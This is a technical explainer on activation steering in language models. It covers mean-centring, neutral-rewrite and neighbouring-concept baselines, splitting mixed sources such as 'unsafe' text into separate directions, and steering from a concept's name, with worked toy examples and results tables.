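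In AxBench, stronger steering made replies steadily less relevant for every method, including both difference in means and sparse autoencoder features. At the earlier layers, the target concept appeared more often as strength increased, then less often. Past that peak, a stronger edit weakens the intended effect and worsens the side effects.

### Why steer at all

Given these results, prompting is the natural first choice for a chat model that only has to mention something. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the comparison favours prompting, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. But prompting helped little in the LinEAS toxicity tests, and it can't replace steering for the biographies, where the model doesn't generate text.

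A steering vector also adds little or no computation and takes up no space in the prompt. The prompts that *AxBench* uses are fairly long, and those in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), written in the same way, average 93 tokens. The model has to process these prompts for each request unless it can reuse stored results.

Unlike fine-tuning, steering with a difference in means requires no retraining. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it also kept a relatively large share of its effect when they cut the number of examples from 144 to a handful, while LoRA and A-PSR needed more data. Its effect was small even with all 144 examples, so this advantage matters most when examples are scarce and a modest change is enough.

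The strength of an effect is harder to adjust with a prompt than with steering. An instruction to be "slightly less hostile" has no reliable scale, but an operator can raise the steering strength in small steps, stop when the side effects become too large, and set it back to zero at any time. The operator can also set different strengths for different users of the same model.

*Steer Like the LLM* reports that adding steering to a prompt consistently made models follow instructions more accurately, although some models became less coherent. Steering requires access to the model's activations, so anyone who can use a model only through a company's text interface has to rely on the prompt.

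## Steering when there is no clear source concept

An operator who wants a model to continue stories as fantasy can easily collect fantasy stories, but it is much less clear what to compare them with, because fantasy has no opposite. Neither does a persona, such as a gruff ship's captain, or a task, such as giving the capital of a named country.

### Three kinds of unclear source

Fantasy, the captain and the capitals all lack an opposite. This is the mildest problem, because the operator doesn't have to remove anything in particular from the text and only needs something sensible to subtract.

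A source concept is mixed when its label covers many different things, as "unsafe" covers both hacking and propaganda. Suppose the toy source consists of equal numbers of threats, centred on (4, 0), and sneers, centred on (0, 0), and the first coordinate doesn't vary within either kind. The source mean is still (2, 0) and the variance of the first coordinate is still 4, but no source text lies near that mean. Adding the usual vector (−2, 1) moves the threats to (2, 1) and the sneers to (−2, 1), on opposite sides of the target mean (0, 1). Matching the covariance as well moves them to (1, 1) and (−1, 1), closer to the target mean but still in two separate clusters.

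A disputed source is one that people can't label consistently, such as condescension. Its μ_s depends on who labels the examples, and adding more examples from the same annotators won't change that. Toxicity is probably both mixed and disputed.

### Mean-centring

The best-known method for a missing opposite subtracts the average of general text. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, start from a simple model of the activations in a set of target texts:

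hᵢ = aᵢd + o + eᵢ

Here d is the direction of the concept and aᵢ is how strongly activation i expresses the concept. The offset o is the same for all the model's activations. The remainder eᵢ is everything else specific to activation i, such as the topic of the sentence.

If the remainders are independent and average zero, they cancel out over many activations, and the target mean approaches

μ_t ≈ ād + o

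where ā is the average of the aᵢ. The offset doesn't cancel, because it is the same every time. To remove it, the researchers average the activations of general text, μ_g, which they assume is close to o. Then

μ_t − μ_g ≈ ād

In the toy example, this gives (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1).

The subtraction matters most when the offset is large. Suppose every toy activation were shifted by a further (20, 0). The target mean would be (20, 1) and the general mean (21, 0), so their directions would be only about 3 degrees apart. Adding the raw target mean to a general text would move it to (41, 1), which nearly doubles the offset and barely adds the concept. Subtracting the general mean from the target mean would still give (−1, 1).

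Jorgensen and colleagues found offsets like this in every model they examined. They also listed the top words for each of three story-genre vectors in GPT-2 XL. At layer 29, the raw averages for fantasy, science fiction and sport all gave the same five words, "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After mean-centring, the list for fantasy began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the list for sport included "victorious" and "cheering".

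### Toxic comments, story genres and capitals

For toxicity, Jorgensen and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the first halves of 95 toxic comments and steered the continuations. They built one target from non-toxic comments and another from 500 short "loving" paragraphs that GPT-3.5 wrote, with lines such as "You are the light that brightens my day". They compared these with the loving average without centring and with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector from Turner and colleagues.

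The centred loving vector produced the least toxic and most positive text of all the methods, and clearly beat the uncentred version. The non-toxic vector lowered toxicity without making the text much more positive. The choice of target examples therefore affects what replaces the toxicity, which is useful to an operator who wants civil text rather than loving text. The labels were far from perfect, though, and one of the five random samples that the paper prints from its non-toxic set is a long "FFFFUUUU".

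Toxicity has an obvious source concept, so that experiment mainly tests whether the method can compete with an ordinary contrast between two concepts. The genre experiment is closer to the problem the method was meant to solve, which is steering without a clear source concept. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 200 short stories in each genre. For each genre, they averaged the stories' activations and subtracted the average activation of 200 web texts similar to GPT-2's training data. They then gave GPT-2 Small half of a story in one genre and added the vector for another genre at layer 3.

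In all three genre changes that were charted, steering made words typical of the new genre more frequent and words typical of the old one rarer. The lists of typical words came from the same sets of stories as the vectors, so the test partly measures whether the model picks up the vocabulary of those stories. The experiment also doesn't include an uncentred vector for comparison. A single example from Llama 2 7B is about a boy who had been kicking a football. Without steering, he wanted to turn professional, and with steering, he found a magical fairy in the garden.

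The capitals come from an experiment on six simple tasks with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. Each target text contains several solved examples of a task, such as countries followed by their capitals. The average activation over such texts is a simple kind of function vector, meant to make the model perform the task without examples. With the vector applied, a prompt such as "England:" should produce "London".

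At layer 15, accuracy over the six tasks was 29.2% with the raw average and 45.7% with the centred one. Most of the gain came from naming capital cities and translating English into French. The gains on opposites, capital letters, past tenses and plurals were small. Todd and colleagues, who introduced function vectors, used the raw average only as a baseline for a more elaborate method, which this experiment does not include.

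Centring didn't help at every layer of GPT-J. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most where the offset is largest, but the size of the offset at a layer didn't predict the gain there. The offset was also much smaller in Llama 2 than in GPT-J, so the raw average may be less misleading in some newer models. An operator should measure the offset before assuming that centring will help as much as it did in 2023.

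### General text is also a source

Subtracting general text still involves choosing a source, though the choice is less visible. The genre vectors point from web pages to short stories by GPT-3.5, so they include every systematic difference between the two. At layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, the words the fantasy vector promotes least include "News", "Advertisement" and "Reply". For science fiction, they include "Reuters", "Opinion" and "votes". These words are typical of the web and have little to do with the opposite of fantasy.

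The derivation treats such differences as part of the concept, because the remainders eᵢ cancel only if they vary from text to text. A property that all the stories share, such as being at most ten lines long, doesn't cancel. A different baseline would give a different vector. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, built a medical vector for two chat models and subtracted activations from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. They chose Alpaca so that an assistant's ordinary habits would cancel. With web pages as the baseline, those habits would have stayed in the vector.

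More is lost when the operator wants something to disappear. Suppose general text consists of a share p_s of source texts, a share p_t of target texts and a share p_o of other texts, whose average is μ_o. Then

μ_t − μ_g = p_s(μ_t − μ_s) + p_o(μ_t − μ_o)

Any target text in the baseline only shortens the vector. But the difference between source and target is weighted by how common the source is in the baseline. If 1% of the baseline text is toxic, the difference between toxic text and the target has a weight of only 0.01, and nearly all the rest of the vector is the difference between ordinary text and the target.

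Moving towards a target can therefore leave a particular harm in place or increase it. Suppose a model has a linear internal score for violence. Adding μ_t − μ_g lowers that score only if the target texts are less violent, on average, than general text. Fantasy stories full of battles might well be more violent than web pages, so steering a crime story towards fantasy would make it more violent. The ordinary difference in means between a violent source and a non-violent target would lower the score.

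The source has three roles, in the map, the gate and the test, and general text can fill only the first. A nearer-mean gate built from μ_g and μ_t would select texts that lack the target, which is nearly all text, so it would treat an insult and a recipe alike. This is a serious problem for toxicity, where the edit should run only when needed, but it hardly matters for fantasy or capitals, where the user decides when to switch the edit on. As before, the test needs prompts that provoke the harm.

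### Neutral rewrites and neighbouring concepts

A neutral rewrite keeps the content of a target text and removes only the concept. If the target text is a captain answering questions, the same model can answer the same questions in its normal voice. If it is fantasy, another model can retell each story as realistic fiction of the same length. The baseline then has the same topic, format and author as the target, so these cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. The tail subtraction that worked best for Ye and colleagues follows the same principle, since it compares the same question with and without the instruction that calls for the target.

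Rewrites work less well when the concept and the content are hard to separate. For example, a realistic retelling of a story about a dragon has to replace the dragon with something, and the vector will also encode whatever replacement the rewriter usually chooses.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) calls reliance on contrastive pairs an inherent limitation of current methods, but also argues that such pairs are easy to make. In its general recipe, the target example is a question joined to the right answer, and the source example is the same question joined to the wrong answer that a sentence-comparison model rates as most similar. The paper tests the recipe with its own method, which rescales a few selected coordinates of the activations instead of adding a vector. On five reasoning and mathematics tasks with Llama 2 7B Chat, average accuracy was 61.5% with pairs from the recipe,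 61.3% with the pairs from its main experiments and 56.0% without steering.

The recipe needs questions with wrong answers, so it doesn't work for targets like fantasy stories, which don't answer a question. It also produces the wrong contrast for the task of naming capitals. If the target is "Australia: Canberra" and the source is "Australia: Wellington", both name a capital, so the task cancels and the vector represents getting the answer right. To make the model perform the task, an operator has to subtract text in which the model isn't performing it.

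Neighbouring concepts are another baseline. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* subtracts μ_G, the average of the means of all available concepts, including the target. With C concepts,

μ_t − μ_G = ((C − 1)/C)(μ_t − the average of the other means)

so including the target only shortens the vector. For the genre experiment, this would mean subtracting the average of the three genres instead of web text. Everything the stories have in common, such as their length and GPT-3.5's style, would cancel. Jorgensen and colleagues didn't try this version.

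On a set of AxBench concepts, centring (subtracting the average of many concepts) steered better than subtracting a single neutral class in all three models tested. But when the collection was skewed, with about 90% of the examples drawn from one cluster of topics, the centred vector's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 out of 2. It had mostly become a topic vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 to that topic's direction.

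Their remedy is to keep only the directions in which the target stands out more than the other concepts do. For each concept c, they compute the scatter

S_c = E[(h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ | c]

which is large in a direction if the concept's texts vary along it or lie far from the overall average. They then form

A = S_t − r × (the average scatter of the other concepts)

where r sets the size of the penalty, and project the steering vector onto the eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues.

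For example, let the first coordinate represent the topic and the second the concept, and let the centred vector be (2, 2). If the target's covariance is the identity, its scatter is [5, 4; 4, 5]. Suppose the other concepts vary widely in topic, with an average scatter of diag(20, 1). With r = 1, A is [−15, 4; 4, 4], and its leading eigenvector is about (0.20, 0.98). Projecting (2, 2) onto this eigenvector gives about (0.5, 2.3), which removes most of the topic component and keeps the concept component.

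With this projection, the score on the skewed data was 0.543, and the cosine similarity with the topic was only 0.071. Five to ten neighbouring concepts gave most of the benefit, and results declined somewhat between 20 and 50.

Whether this works better than prompting depends on the target. On AxBench's topics, prompting scored higher, 0.97 to 0.78 on Llama 3.1 8B. For the Big Five personality traits, the closest of these tests to a persona, steering did better on all three models. It scored 83.1 out of 100 on Llama, compared with 75.2 for prompting, but led by only half a point on Qwen3 8B. Steering used settings tuned for each concept, while prompting used a single short instruction, so a better prompt might close some of the gaps where steering leads.

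### Splitting a mixed source

The toy threats and sneers need different shifts, (−4, 1) and (0, 1), to reach the target mean. If the parts are known, the operator can label them separately and fit a map for each. Gating may then be hard, because it requires distinguishing between several sources and the target. The sneers are only 1 away from the target mean, so a nearest-mean rule would often misclassify sneers as target examples and vice versa.

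If the parts aren't known, Hiramatsu and colleagues offer a way to find them. They compared answers rated most severe in a safety data set with answers rated safe.

1. Match each token's activation from an unsafe answer with the most similar activation from a safe one, by cosine similarity. The two tokens then tend to have similar meanings, so the difference mostly reflects their context.
2. Subtract to get thousands of small steering vectors.
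3. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 16 latents, and about four of them are active at a time.
4. Steer with each latent's vector, and have a language model describe the effect.
5. Discard the vectors that are irrelevant, inconsistent or duplicates.

At layer 13 of Qwen 2.5 7B, "unsafe" split into seven directions, including ones for cyberattacks, explosives, human trafficking and misinformation. These topics have little in common except that they are all labeled unsafe.

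The researchers measured how consistent a direction is by steering answers to 128 ordinary instructions and having a language model name the main concept added to each answer. The table gives the average cosine similarity between these descriptions, first for the plain difference in means and then for the separate directions.

| Model and layer | Unsafe text | Medical text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 13 | 0.504 / 0.438 | 0.185 / 0.331 |
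| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 20 | 0.241 / 0.423 | 0.205 / 0.329 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.193 / 0.551 | 0.176 / 0.455 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.155 / 0.291 | 0.143 / 0.406 |

The separate directions were more consistent in seven of the eight comparisons. In the exception, the vector for "unsafe" represented little except cyberattacks. Averaging a mixed source into a single vector can therefore blend its parts or let one part dominate. Someone who subtracted the "unsafe" vector might remove talk of hacking and conclude that the steering had worked, even though the other harms remained.

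A target concept can also be a mixture. The medical vector, measured against general instructions, combined cell biology, treatments, diseases and a tendency to cite research. In one model, one of the separate directions represented frequent use of the word "patients".

Some of the improvement comes from the last step, since discarding inconsistent vectors raises the average consistency of the rest. The researchers checked this by filtering randomly chosen differences the same way, and the autoencoder's directions were still more consistent in most settings. These tests only add each direction to ordinary answers, so an operator who wants to subtract a direction to remove one kind of harm would have to test that separately.

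### Directions without contrasting texts

A sparse autoencoder trained on general text learns thousands of directions without anyone choosing a source concept. The operator finds a latent that matches the target concept and adds its vector to the model's activations. In principle, this suits targets with no clear opposite, but the operator still needs examples to find the right latent and check its effect. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, steering with sparse autoencoders is harder to evaluate and has shown no clear advantage in comparable settings, which is consistent with its low score in AxBench.

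Training can also replace the contrast. *HyperSteer* (2025) uses a hypernetwork, a separate network that produces steering vectors for the main model. It learns from instructions paired with answers that show the target, and its training data leaves out AxBench's negative examples, which are mainly used to detect concepts. One version still depends on negative examples indirectly, because it learns to reproduce steering vectors that other researchers trained with them.

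The most economical approach needs only the concept's name. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, ask a model to remember a concept, such as "black hole", and follow the request with a fixed sentence about Paris being the capital of France. They read the activations at selected tokens j of that sentence, subtract a background mⱼ for each position, and take a weighted average:

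v = Σ wⱼ(hⱼ − mⱼ), with the weights wⱼ adding up to 1

This closely resembles mean-centring. The sentence about Paris is always the same, so its content is part of the background, and what remains after removing the background should come from the concept.

Their experiments also test how much less effective an edit is when it ignores the source concept. Each prompt depends on a concept that it doesn't name. For example, a question about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light depends on "black hole", and the answer is "event horizon". The researchers tried to make the model answer as if the prompt had implied a different concept. They either just added the new concept's direction or removed the old concept's component first.

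The table gives percentages of 2,400 trials per model. A swap is clean if the new answer is among the model's ten most likely answers and the old one isn't.

| Model | Old answer still in top ten: add only | Old answer still in top ten: remove and add | Clean swap: add only | Clean swap: remove and add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7 | 17.2 | 22.2 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.2 | 11.8 | 31.8 | 44.2 |
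| Qwen3 14B | 38.6 | 16.2 | 24.8 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 48.7 | 31.8 | 6.8 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.3 | 3.8 | 54.9 | 59.0 |

Without the removal step, the old answer remained more than twice as often on four of the five models. Removing the old concept without adding a new one produced the new answer in only about 4 to 5% of trials. Both steps matter, and removal requires knowing the source concept.

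These are facts with short answers, so the percentages may not hold for style or toxicity. The method also needs a name for the concept that the model understands. "Black hole" works and "fantasy" probably does too, but a company's house style may exist only as a folder of examples.

### Which route fits which case

The choice of source depends first on whether steering has to remove something specific. If it doesn't, the source is only a baseline, and the best baseline resembles the target as closely as possible in everything except the concept. If it does, the operator needs examples of what to remove, or at least a name for it, even if these are incomplete.

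| Case | What to subtract | When to apply the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing opposite, and the examples are easy to rewrite | Neutral rewrites of the same texts | On request |
| Missing opposite, with several related targets | The average of the related targets | On request |
| Missing opposite, with only a pile of examples | General text in the same format | On request |
| Only a name for the target | The background of a fixed prompt, and the source's component if the source has a name | On request |
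| Mixed source | A separate mean for each part | When a gate detects that part |
| Disputed source | The mean of the texts that annotators agree on | When a gate detects a clear case |

When the source concept mixes several parts, it makes sense to start with the most harmful one and test each part on its own prompts, because an average score could hide a failure on one of them. If a disputed concept shows up in a model's choice of words, the operator can also sort prompts by the model's predictions, as Cyberey and colleagues did for gender. If annotators agree on almost no examples, the operator can still steer towards a well-defined target, such as "polite", but can claim only that the text became more polite.
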